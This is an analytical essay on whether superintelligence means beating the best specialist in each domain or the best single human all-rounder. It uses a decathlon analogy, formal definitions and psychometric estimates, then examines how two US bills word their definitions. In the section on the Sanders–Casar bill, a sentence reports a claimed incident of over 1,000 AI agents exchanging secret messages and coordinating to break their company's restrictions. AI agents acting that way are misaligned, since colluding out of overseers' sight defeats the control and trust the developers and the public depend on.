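# Best specialist in each field or best single all-rounder: whom an AI must beat to count as superintelligent

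## The two comparisons and why they differ

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI with human-level ability across most cognitive work. Writers define both terms differently, and much of the disagreement is about which humans they compare AI with. This matters for policy because some people, including Aguirre (2025) in the essay *Keep the Future Human*, want governments to stop companies from building such systems.

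A rule of this kind needs a trigger, which is a condition in a law, treaty or policy that starts a ban, halt or review once a system meets it. In a capability-triggered halt, the condition is a level of ability. Developers may continue until some system can do what the rule describes, and then they must stop.

Suppose an official must decide whether a model violates a ban on AI that exceeds "human performance across most domains". A domain is a field of cognitive work, such as contract law or organic chemistry, in which performance can be ranked. Even after testing the model in every domain, the official may still be unable to decide, because the ban doesn't specify whose performance counts. Its wording allows two comparisons. The developer's lawyers will compare the model with the best chemist in chemistry and the best tax lawyer in tax law, while a campaigner will ask them to name one living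 person who can do as much as the model can.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) raise the same question ("compared to which humans?") in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, but leave the detailed discussion out of scope, which is reasonable because rough labels are enough for their purpose. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that "human level" has no fixed reference point and cannot support a theoretical definition. That seems right about theoretical definitions, but the official doesn't need a theory of the representative human, only a clause that says which humans the AI is compared with.

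A definition's comparison class is the set of humans whose performance an AI must match or exceed. Under the specialist standard, the AI must match or beat the best human in each domain, who may be a different person each time. The word "most" in a clause would relax this to more than half of the domains, but the AI would still be compared with the best human in each one. Under the all-rounder standard, the AI must beat every individual human across all domains taken together, so each person's weak fields count along with their strong ones. One can make this comparison by counting the domains in which the AI beats that person or by comparing total scores.

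### The decathlon

Athletics has both kinds of champion. A decathlete competes in ten track and field events over two days, a scoring table converts each time, height or distance into points, and the highest total wins. Kevin Mayer of France set the world record of 9,126 points at Talence in September 2018 (IAAF, 2018). Mayer holds none of the world records in the individual events, which all belong to specialists. Ja'Kobe Tharp set the 110 m hurdles record of 12.75 seconds in June 2026 (World Athletics, *Tharp breaks world 110m hurdles record in Eugene*, 2026), and Armand Duplantis set the pole vault record of 6.31 m in March 2026 (Pulse Sports, *Sabastian Sawe, Mondo Duplantis' World Records Among 7 Ratified by World Athletics*, 2026).

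Now add a robot that earns about 1,000 points in every event.

| Event | Mayer's record decathlon | Specialist world record | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 10.55 s | 9.58 s (Usain Bolt) | 10.39 s |
| 110 m hurdles | 13.75 s | 12.75 s (Ja'Kobe Tharp) | 13.80 s |
| Pole vault | 5.45 m | 6.31 m (Armand Duplantis) | 5.28 m |
| Discus | 50.54 m | 75.56 m (Mykolas Alekna) | 56.17 m |
| Total for all ten events | 9,126 points | 12,687 points | about 10,000 points |

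The robot has a higher total than any decathlete in history, and it beats Mayer's marks in seven of the ten events, all but the hurdles, the long jump and the pole vault. It loses to the specialists in all ten events, mostly by wide margins. Duplantis clears a bar a metre higher, and Alekna throws the discus 19 metres further. So the robot passes the total-score form of the all-rounder standard but fails the specialist standard, and it would still fail if that standard required it to win only most events.

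The ten specialist world records would earn 12,687 points under decathlon scoring, as the table shows. That is 39% more than Mayer's total, and no single athlete has come close to it. Even the best marks ever set in each event during a decathlon, which belong to many different athletes, add up to only 10,685 points.

The specialist standard requires winning ten separate contests, so a total above 12,687 points is not enough to meet it. A robot that threw the javelin out of the stadium could score more than that and still lose the 1500 m to a good club runner.

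### Why the gap is wider for knowledge work

The gap between a human all-rounder and the specialists is smaller in the decathlon than it would be across knowledge work. Mayer earned 72% of the specialists' combined points, but there are only ten events, he trained for all of them, and sprint speed helps in several. Nobody has time to train for all of knowledge work. Someone who has spent twenty years becoming a leading surgeon is close to a layperson in tax law. If the list of domains runs to hundreds of professions and sciences, even the most learned person alive will score near the bottom in nearly all of them.

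*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human-based definitions of AGI partly on the ground that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. *The Relativity of AGI* describes human competence as an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks set by environment and culture. For the official with the clause, this means that "better than any one person at everything taken together" is a far lower bar than it sounds.

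However, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a very gifted person may be a better all-rounder than the surgeon example implies. This objection has some force when the domains are basic abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention and reasoning, and one can imagine a person who ranks high in most of them. The objection has much less force for learned expertise, because even a very gifted person needs years of study to learn the tax code. The gap between the two standards is therefore smaller when the domains are a short list of abilities than when they are a long list of professions.

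AI developers face no such limit of years, because they train a single model on text from every field at once. Aguirre writes that the models current in early 2025 were trained on a large fraction of all the quality text ever written, along with libraries of sound, images and video. Genewein and colleagues list further advantages that a surgeon or a tax lawyer cannot have. An operator can copy a digital system exactly, including whatever it has learned so far. Copies working on different tasks can also pool what they learn, in some cases by averaging the adjustments that training makes to their internal numbers.

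A model that matched a competent practitioner in each of several hundred fields would therefore outscore every human by a wide margin across the whole list, even if it lost to the best specialist in every field. The robot was in the same position, but the gap between the two standards is much larger here.

Real models are less even than that. Researchers call their profile jagged because their abilities are far above human level in some domains and below it in others. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to a linguistics mailing list, traces the word to a 2023 paper that Ethan Mollick co-wrote on a "jagged technological frontier" and to Andrej Karpathy, who wrote of "jagged intelligence" in 2024. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as performing at expert level on many challenging tasks while failing others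 that are simple for most people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems make small errors that derail long projects, generate false statements, and cannot yet do housework because they do not integrate with robot bodies.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025 that newer models have long since overtaken, on ten cognitive components worth 10% each. Full marks are set at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, nothing for storing new long-term memories, and 57% overall. Because each component is capped at 10%, greater skill at mathematics could not make up for the zero on memory. A system with such uneven abilities can therefore score below a fairly ordinary human on a test that gives no credit for surplus ability.

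The two standards treat jaggedness differently. When the all-rounder standard compares total scores, a system's strong domains can make up for its weak ones. The specialist standard requires the system to beat the best human in every domain, so a system that far outperforms every human in 299 domains but trails the best human in the 300th does not meet it.

### Other yardsticks in use

Other comparison classes are in circulation too, and a clause that names no humans at all could in principle mean any of them. From the least demanding upwards:

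- An average adult. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, while Burnell and colleagues propose testing against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
- A typical professional. The "Levels of AGI" scale from Google DeepMind, as *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) restates it, calls a system competent if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults. The expert level begins at the 90th percentile and the virtuoso level at the 99th.
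- The best specialist in each domain. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper, has the word "supercompetent" for an AI that is better than every human in every productive domain.
- A team. For superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues ask that a system reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.
- Humanity combined. Aguirre reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform collective human expertise.

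This list omits the all-rounder standard. When many professional domains are counted, that standard belongs below the second item, somewhere between an average adult and a typical professional in each field, although "better than every human being" sounds as if it should be near the top. No human being reaches the level of a typical professional in more than a handful of fields, so a system that reached that level in all of them would already beat every individual under any ordinary way of adding up scores.

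The labels "AGI" and "superintelligence" don't settle which comparison is meant, because researchers define them differently. Aguirre defines "full" AGI as performance at or above top human expert level in essentially all cognitive tasks, and adds that no single human has this type of intelligence, only a large collection of top experts. Genewein and colleagues place a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks above AGI, as arguably a form of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people from their definition of AGI. The same system could therefore be AGI under one of these definitions and well past it under another. The percentile scale is more exact, though *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) marks it down because the step from percentiles to levels needs further specification.

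### What a wrong reading costs

Some proposed limits avoid the problem. Aguirre, for example, would cap the computation developers may use to train and run a system, which a regulator can count without testing any humans. A capability trigger refers to what a system can do, which is closer to what people worry about. But somebody has to decide whether the system has reached the line, and a mistake about the comparison class can move that line a long way.

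If the drafters meant the specialist standard but the official applies the all-rounder standard, the halt comes too early. It stops a model that no leading specialist would regard as a rival, and perhaps one that hospitals, laboratories and millions of other users already rely on. They lose a useful tool, and any research it was speeding up slows down. Even people who favour strict limits may object. Aguirre wants to keep what he calls Tool AI, controllable systems that combine narrow AI with general-purpose AI at about average human level, and a halt at that level could ban those systems too. An early halt also somewhat weakens the rule itself, because an authority that finds it has outlawed much of the software it uses will be tempted not to enforce the rule, and developers will then take it less seriously.

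The opposite mistake is to apply the specialist standard where the drafters meant the lower one. The halt then doesn't take effect until the AI catches up in its weakest domains. If its abilities are uneven, that could be long after it has surpassed every human in the few domains that worried the drafters. A model might be better than any living person at breaking into computer networks and still not trigger the halt because it is worse than the best literary translator at translating literature. Reading "most" strictly helps only a little, because dangerous domains may be a small share of any list.

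Lateness could matter most in AI research. Aguirre expects that once AI systems are as competent as human researchers at AI research alone, they will probably set off a runaway in capability. If he is right, a halt that waits for the remaining domains would start after the runaway it was supposed to prevent. How much weight to put on this depends on how likely one thinks such a runaway is, which is disputed. An authority that halts too late may have nothing left that it can stop, whereas it can lift a halt that came too early, although patients cannot recover the time they went without a treatment.

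## Writing each comparison exactly and working out the gap

An official can avoid both mistakes if the clause, or guidance issued with it, states the comparison as a formula. Let a(d) be the AI's score in domain d, and s(h, d) the score of human h in the same domain. Assume for now that we have measured all these scores.

Under the specialist standard, the following must hold in every domain d:

a(d) ≥ the highest s(h, d) of any human h

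Drafters can relax this by requiring it only in a stated share of the domains, such as more than half. The all-rounder standard has two versions. In the total-score version, the following must hold for every human h:

sum of a(d) over all domains > sum of s(h, d) over all domains

In the head-to-head version, the condition for every human h is:

a(d) > s(h, d) in more than half of the domains

The head-to-head version looks very like the specialist standard relaxed to "most". Both compare a(d) with s(h, d), and both contain the phrases "for most domains" and "for every human". They differ in the order of those two phrases:

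- Relaxed specialist standard: for most domains, for every human, the AI does at least as well.
- Head-to-head version: for every human, for most domains, the AI does better.

The first comparison requires one fixed list, covering most domains, on which nobody beats the AI. The second allows a different list for each person, and no domain has to appear on every list. The phrase "outperforms every human in most domains" can mean either, because English grammar allows either "every human" or "most domains" to be applied first.

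### Three people and an AI

A world with three people and three domains is enough to separate the standards. Scores run from 0 to 10.

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Ben | 3 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| Cy | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| AI | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best human in each domain | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

The AI has the highest total score. It also beats each person in two of the three domains: Ann in domains 2 and 3, Ben in 1 and 3, and Cy in 1 and 2. It therefore passes both versions of the all-rounder standard. But it trails the best human by three points in every domain, so it fails the specialist standard, and would fail even if that standard required beating the best human in only one domain instead of most.

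The two all-rounder versions can also give different results for the same AI. An AI that scored 4 in every domain would still beat each person in two of the three domains, but its total of 12 would be lower than anyone's. An AI that scored 10, 2 and 4 would have a higher total than anyone, at 16, but Cy would beat it in domains 2 and 3.

Another weakness of totals is that they depend on the marking scheme. If the examiners mark domain 1 out of 100 instead of 10, Ann has 96 points and the AI with three sixes has 72, although nobody's ability has changed. This change doesn't affect the specialist standard or the head-to-head version, because they use only the order of scores within a domain. A drafter who prefers totals therefore also has to fix the scale of every test.

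### Which standard implies which

An AI that meets the specialist standard in every domain also meets the other two, except in one odd case involving ties. For any person h, the AI scores at least as high as the best human in each domain, who scores at least as high as h, so a(d) ≥ s(h, d) everywhere. The AI and h can tie only in a domain where h is the best human. If nobody is the best in half or more of the domains, the AI must therefore beat h in more than half of them, which meets the head-to-head standard. The differences a(d) − s(h, d) are never negative and at least one is positive, so the AI's total is higher too. If the specialist standard requires the AI to exceed the best human rather than match them, ties are impossible and the proof needs no condition on how many domains one person leads.

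The converse fails, as the table shows.

If the specialist standard requires the AI to win in only "most" domains, only half of this result holds. The AI still passes head-to-head (again leaving ties aside), because wherever it beats the best human, it beats everybody. But it may now fail on total score. For example, if a fourth person, Dee, scores 8 in every domain and an AI scores 10, 10 and 0, the AI beats everyone in two of the three domains, but Dee has 24 points and the AI has 20. An AI with one serious gap can therefore meet the relaxed specialist standard and still have a lower total score than a good human all-rounder.

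Published definitions are close to the specialist standard or stricter. Genewein and colleagues use a large team of experts as their bar. The team may recruit from all of humanity and let its best member do the work, so its score in a domain is never below the highest s(h, d). An AI that clears this bar in a domain has therefore met the specialist standard there.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sorts tasks into families and uses a formula that also accounts for measurement error. For each family, the formula subtracts the average quality of a group of human experts from the AI's average quality, then divides the difference by its standard error (the spread of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks). The AI passes the family if the result reaches a threshold such as 2. Coverage is the share of families passed. The top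 level, superintelligence, requires full coverage and also has conditions on self-improvement, coordination and embodiment.

This formula would cause trouble in a law because its threshold measures confidence that the AI is ahead, not how far ahead it is. If the AI's average lead is a tenth of the task-by-task spread, the result is 1 on a test of 100 tasks and 2 on a test of 400. The same AI would fail the shorter test and pass the longer one, so a drafter would need to specify the number of tasks or add a minimum lead.

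### How far apart the standards are

The three-person table shows that the gap exists, but not how large it is in a world of 8 billion people. A simple statistical model gives a rough estimate. Suppose there are 50 domains and skill in each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) across the world's population. Skill is measured in standard deviations above the mean. About 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above it, and about 2.3% are more than two. Every pair of skills has the same correlation r, which is 0 if skill in one domain doesn't help predict skill in the other and 1 if it predicts it exactly. The AI is equally good at everything.

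How good is the best specialist? A natural marker is the level that one person in 8 billion exceeds on average. *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013) gives a close approximation. For n people, let L be the natural logarithm of n²/2π. The level is then

√(L − ln L + (ln L − 2)/L)

With n at 8 billion, L is 43.77 and ln L is 3.78, so the expression under the root is 43.77 − 3.78 + 0.04 = 40.03, and the level is 6.33. The top person's average score is slightly higher, because the top score is sometimes far above this level. A formula quoted in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives an average of 6.42, but the difference is too small to matter here.

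The best all-rounder is lower because nobody is exceptional at everything. A person's average over the 50 domains has variance

r + (1 − r)/50

At r = 0.4, the variance of the averages is 0.412 and their standard deviation is 0.642, so the best average in the world is about 6.33 × 0.642 = 4.1. At r = 0.1, the variance is 0.118, the standard deviation is 0.344 and the best average is about 2.2. An AI that is equally good in every field has to exceed these levels to beat the best all-rounder on total score.

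The head-to-head version depends on a person's median skill across the 50 domains, because the AI doesn't win a majority against someone who matches it in 25 of them. A median varies a little more than an average, so replacing (1 − r)/50 with roughly 1.57 times that amount gives the levels in the third column below.

| Correlation between skills | Level that beats the best total | Level that beats every person in most domains | People still better than the AI in each domain, at the level in the second column |
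|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 billion |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 120 million |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 13 million |
| 0.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | about 1 |

For an evenly skilled AI, the version of the all-rounder standard that the drafters choose hardly matters, but the choice between the all-rounder and the specialist matters a great deal unless skills are almost perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, an AI could have a higher total score than any person while 120 million people were better than it at chemistry and another 120 million, mostly different people, were better at tax law.

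Replacing "most" domains with "all" raises the threshold by only about half a standard deviation, while changing the comparison class moves it by two to four. In the same calculation, an AI needs to score about 6.4 standard deviations to beat the best specialist in more than half of the 50 domains and about 6.9 to beat the best specialist in all of them, because a few of the 50 record-holders will score unusually high.

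A more familiar level gives a feel for this. Suppose the AI is at the 90th percentile in every domain, so that 800 million people beat it in each. If skills are independent, a given person beats it in any one domain with probability 0.1. The chance of doing so in exactly 25 of the 50 is

126 trillion × 0.1²⁵ × 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.9 in a trillion

where 126 trillion is the number of ways to choose 25 domains from 50. Adding the chances for 26 domains and more brings this to about 1.0 in a trillion. Multiplied by 8 billion people, it comes to 0.008 expected persons. So there is a better than 99% chance that nobody alive could hold this AI to a draw, and it would pass the head-to-head version although a tenth of humanity beats it at any given task.

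With a correlation of 0.4, the same AI fails. Each skill is then √0.4 times a person's general ability plus √0.6 times a part specific to the domain. The 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so a person has an even chance of reaching it in each domain if their general ability is 1.28/√0.4 = 2.03 standard deviations above the mean. About 2.1% of people are above that level. Some people just below it also reach the 90th percentile in 25 domains by luck, and they slightly outnumber the people just above it who fall short by bad luck, so the total share is about 2.5%, or 200 million people.

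If 10% of people beat the AI in each domain, at most 20% can beat it in half or more of the domains, whatever the correlations are. This is because the average person beats it in 10% of domains, and a share larger than 20% would push that average above 10%.

### Why the best in one field is seldom the best in another

The essay *why the tails come apart* uses basketball to explain why a correlation of 0.4 leaves so large a gap. Height helps, but the tallest players are not the best. Very few people are extremely tall, so few of them will also be extremely agile. Many more people are very tall, and the best player usually comes from that larger group. A reader who ran simulations reported in a comment on the essay that the correlation had to exceed about 0.95 before the same person was likely to come top on both measures.

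In the 8-billion-person calculation, the world's best chemist is 6.3 standard deviations above the mean in chemistry. Their expected level in tax law is 6.3 times the correlation between the two abilities. If the correlation is 0.4, their expected level is 2.5, which is very good, but about 46 million people are better. If it is 0.1, their expected level is 0.6, and about 2 billion people are better.

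### How closely human abilities go together

The answer depends heavily on r, which psychologists have measured for more than a century. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes the positive correlations between tests of quite different mental abilities as among the best-replicated findings in psychology. Psychologists often summarise these correlations with a general factor called g, though they still dispute what it is. One account in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* is that any two tests share some basic mental processes. If so, r depends partly on how the tests are built, and a regulator who chooses the domains will influence it without meaning to.

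*Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent compilation for this purpose. It draws 47,231 correlations from the manuals of 122 standardised test batteries, covering eight broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and processing speed, and five mathematical skills. Every average correlation was positive, and most were 0.30 to 0.50 or higher. The broad abilities correlated with g at between 0.43 and 0.70. If g alone linked two abilities, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with g, or about 0.2 to 0.5. Individual tables vary more than these averages, and *g versus c* notes that low, zero and even negative values appear often. Still, 0.4 is a fair round number for the correlation between basic abilities.

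Learned knowledge is less tightly linked across fields. Rusche and Ziegler (2023), in *Measuring Domain-Specific Knowledge*, gave 1,450 Germans an online quiz whose final version covered 16 fields, from classical music to physics. The median correlation between fields was 0.19. The correlation was 0.52 between chemistry and physics but 0.01 between chemistry and modern literature.

These figures are probably somewhat too low. Each participant answered only three questions per field, and the researchers filled in the rest statistically. Short tests are noisy, and noise lowers the measured correlation. The typical reliability of the field scores was about 0.7, and dividing by it, the usual correction, would raise 0.19 to about 0.27. However, the questions tested facts such as the symbol for lithium, and knowing such facts is far from being able to work as a chemist.

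A school-based test points the other way. *Environment-Specific vs. General Knowledge and Their Role in Pro-environmental Behavior* used a German test that also spans 16 fields but follows the national curriculum. Earlier analyses of that test had found a strong general factor and little that was specific to any field. I would expect this of school knowledge, because pupils have to study all the subjects at once, so a diligent pupil does well in most of them.

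After school, people instead specialize by choosing an occupation and dropping other subjects. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* quotes the view that adults probably have as many domains of knowledge as there are occupations.

For professional expertise the correlation is probably lower still, because expertise depends on practice, and practice in one field does little to improve skill in another. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on cognitive ability, but it finds evidence against the idea that training in chess or music improves unrelated skills. Able people seem to be drawn to chess, or to stay with it. *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* (Sala and Gobet, 2020) likewise describes transfer as limited to the trained domain and, at best, similar ones. *No level up!* reports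 that even within their own field, specialists who face problems from a neighbouring branch fall back on general rules of thumb and lose part of their advantage.

*The predictors of general knowledge* cites a finding that fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, predicts about 10% of the variation in general knowledge. This gives a rough estimate of how strongly professional skills correlate. If fluid intelligence also explained 10% of the variation in each skill, and nothing else linked the skills, any two of them would correlate at 0.1. Shared schooling would raise this correlation, and competition for time would lower it, though only slightly when there are many fields. If everyone divided the same number of working hours among 50 fields, hours in any two fields would correlate at about −0.02 on average.

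The evidence on creative work is less clear. *General and Domain-Specific Contributions to Creative Ideation and Creative Performance* cites an average correlation of 0.18 between three kinds of artwork by the same children, but also cites studies in which people's creative activities in different fields were significantly correlated.

Correlations between abilities may be weaker among able people, which complicates the calculation because the best all-rounder is found at the top of the range. Psychologists call this pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* cites a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, split by their score on a verbal test. A single factor accounted for 36.2% of the variation in seven other tests among the high scorers and 43.6% among the low scorers. If all seven tests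 were equally related, those shares would correspond to correlations of about 0.26 and 0.34. The pattern is similar in Rusche and Ziegler's data, where science and humanities knowledge correlated at 0.20 among members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, and at 0.31 among other participants.

The law is disputed. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10 and found differences in the expected direction, but most were not significant. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed by simulation that illness or low motivation on the day of the test could produce the same pattern. If the law holds, the best all-rounder is weaker than the table implies and the gap is wider.

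For a list of basic abilities, then, the row for a correlation of 0.4 applies, and the all-rounder standard is about two standard deviations below the specialist standard. For a list of professions, a correlation between 0.1 and 0.2 seems more plausible, which puts the all-rounder standard three and a half to four standard deviations below the specialist standard.

### What the estimate leaves out

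The assumption most likely to mislead is that the AI is equally good at everything. If its abilities are uneven, the two all-rounder versions can give different answers, because the total-score version depends on the AI's average and the head-to-head version depends mainly on its middling domains. An AI could score 10 in half of the domains and 0 in the other half. Its average of 5 would beat the best human total at a correlation of 0.4, but it would be no better than an average person in the 25 domains where it scores 0. Many people are above average in all 25, and each of them would draw with the AI, so it would not win a majority of domains against them.

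The bell curve is also doubtful for expertise. Most of the world's 8 billion people have never practised law or organic chemistry, so scores would bunch near the bottom, with a small trained group far above. This probably widens the gap. Suppose an AI is slightly better than a newly qualified practitioner in all 50 fields, that nobody without training can match it, and that nobody has trained in more than five fields. Each person would then lose to the AI in at least 45 fields, but most experienced practitioners would beat it in their own field.

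Real correlations are uneven, as chemistry and physics show, but this does not affect the total-score figures, which depend only on the average correlation. The number of domains matters more when correlations are low. At a correlation of 0.1, the level needed to beat the best total is 2.8 with 10 domains, 2.2 with 50 and 2.0 with 500. A drafter who splits broad fields into many narrow ones therefore makes the all-rounder standard somewhat easier to meet.

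## Reading bills that say only "human"

Legislators write that an AI "exceeds human performance" instead of giving a formula, and it can be hard for an official to work out which formula they meant. Two bills in the US Congress define superintelligence by comparison with "human" performance without specifying which humans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in September 2026, which would permanently ban superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the other a year earlier, to create a programme to evaluate advanced AI.

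### Five questions for any definition

An official can find out how much a definition settles by asking five questions about it.

1. Which humans? "Any human", "the best human experts" and "a typical adult" each name a comparison class, but the bare adjective "human" names only a species. English speakers use it for ordinary people and for extreme ones. Human hearing ends at about 20,000 hertz because a healthy young person's does, whereas a climb "beyond human endurance" would defeat the toughest climber alive.

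2. Domain by domain, or taken together? Often the only clue is a preposition, and "across" is a poor one. If rainfall exceeded last year's across most counties, one checks each county. If a party outpolled its rival across the northern counties, one adds up the votes, and the party may have lost several of the counties. "In each domain" or "overall" would be clearer.

3. Match or exceed? In the formulas this choice decides only ties, but it matters more in testing, because no test is exact. Suppose an AI averages 70 points and the humans 71, with a margin of error of 3 points. The AI arguably matches the humans, but nobody could show that it exceeds them. And on a test where the best humans get full marks, an AI can match them but never exceed them.

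4. How many domains? "Most" needs a complete list, because nobody can identify more than half of an unknown total. "A broad range" does not: forty fields are a broad range whether the full list has 60 or 600. The unit matters too. Suppose law and accounting have 10 tasks each and programming has 80, and an AI wins all the programming tasks and no others. It wins 80% of the tasks but only one domain in three.

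5. One model, or a system of many? A company can put a hundred specialised models behind one chat window and send each question to the model that handles it best. If the hundred count as one AI, comparing them with a single human all-rounder is rather like entering a whole athletics team in the decathlon as one competitor. The specialist standard is fairer here, because it also draws on a different person for each field.

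### The Sanders–Casar ban

Sanders and Casar described superintelligence differently in two documents dated 3 September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as a system that can, across "a broad range of domains or tasks", "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". A system that equals humans would meet the definition in the summary but not the one in the press release.

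They introduced the bill on 23 September. The release for that day, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, defines superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". This wording drops "match" and replaces "a broad range of domains or tasks" with "most domains".

A court would apply the bill's text, not a summary. Stan (2026) writes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill's definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. This matches the release on "exceeds" and "most" but restores "or tasks", which could matter. In the programming example above, a prosecutor could count tasks and find that the AI wins most of them, although it loses in two domains out of three. Stan is paraphrasing, so an official should check the bill's text for these words and for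 the phrase about easy modification, which appears in neither the later release nor Stan's article. If that phrase is still in the bill, the ban also covers systems that don't meet the definition but that a developer could make meet it with a little extra training.

#### Whether the first wording banned AGI

One objection to the first wording is that it covers AGI as well as superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes AGI as theoretical AI that could equal human reasoning, and superintelligence as AI that goes beyond it. A system that equals humans also "matches" them, so a ban worded like the summary of 3 September would have covered both.

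OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it does qualify, and if AGI means equalling humans in a broad range of fields, OpenAI had just released a product that the bill, as summarized, would forbid anyone to deploy. Whether Astra or any other current model meets such a definition depends on test results.

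Sanders and Casar gave no reason for the new wording in their release. Roll Call reported that Casar told reporters the bill would not pause all AI systems and was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. Removing "match" only partly answers the objection. If AGI means a system at about the median human level, as Genewein and colleagues define it, then an AGI slightly above that median exceeds the average person, and the revised wording still bans it if "human" means an average person. The change therefore protects AGI only if "human" means somebody better than average, which the sponsors did not specify.

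#### How much the revision changed

Suppose "a broad range" means 15 of the 50 domains in the earlier model, where the AI is evenly skilled. Under the specialist standard, an AI that must beat the best human in 26 domains instead of 15 needs to be only about a tenth of a standard deviation better.

The change is larger in the head-to-head version of the all-rounder standard. The AI must beat each person in 26 domains instead of 15, including some in which that person is fairly strong. At a correlation of 0.1 between skills, this raises the required level from about 1.8 to 2.3. But at the same correlation, the choice between the best specialist and the best all-rounder makes a difference of about four standard deviations. Sanders and Casar tightened the requirement on the number of domains but did not specify which of the two the AI must beat.

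Neither version settles whether several models can be counted together. The summary refers to "an artificial intelligence system" and the release to "an AI", both singular. Under the Dictionary Act, a federal statute, singular words in acts of Congress include the plural unless the context indicates otherwise. This helps a prosecutor, though a defendant could answer that two systems that each fall short do not become one system that qualifies. The sponsors' example favours counting them together. Their press release of 3 September described more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) exchanging secret messages and coordinating to break the company's restrictions. A ban that ignored what such a group can do jointly would not cover the incident the sponsors used to argue for it.

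#### The parts that need no human comparison

The ban also has a second, alternative test. In the summary, it covered any AI with "sufficient capabilities" to plan how to disempower humanity and carry out the plan, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The later release adds the destruction of humanity and drops "undermining", a word that some officials might have applied to an effective propaganda tool. An AI that meets this test is superintelligence under the bill even if it translates poetry badly, so nobody has to identify the best translator.

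Other provisions also don't depend on a human score. According to Roll Call, the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan reports that the bill would put a pause on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

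These provisions limit the harm from reading the first limb too strictly. A model that is extremely dangerous in biology but mediocre elsewhere could fall short in the comparison with humans and still be banned as a precursor. The provisions don't help if an official reads "human" too loosely, because the first limb alone is then enough to ban the system.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill

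Hawley and Blumenthal put their definition before the U.S. Congress in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), also known as S. 2938. Under it, superintelligence is AI that has all of three characteristics, or that someone can easily modify to have them:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
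- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". Hawley and Blumenthal specifically mention decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
- It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

The second characteristic is so close to the Sanders–Casar summary that Sanders and Casar probably adapted it from Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. It is one of three conditions in that bill, but it is enough by itself in the Sanders–Casar ban.

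| Question | Ban, summary of 3 September | Ban, release of 23 September | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which humans? | Open ("human") | Open ("human") | Open ("human") |
| Domain by domain or together? | Open ("across") | Open ("across") | Open ("across") |
| Match or exceed? | Match is enough | Must exceed | Match is enough |
| How many domains? | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains | Most domains or tasks |
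| One model or many? | "An artificial intelligence system" | "An AI" | "Artificial intelligence", defined as a technology |
| Other characteristics | Or can disempower humanity | Or can destroy or disempower humanity | And autonomy, and self-modification |

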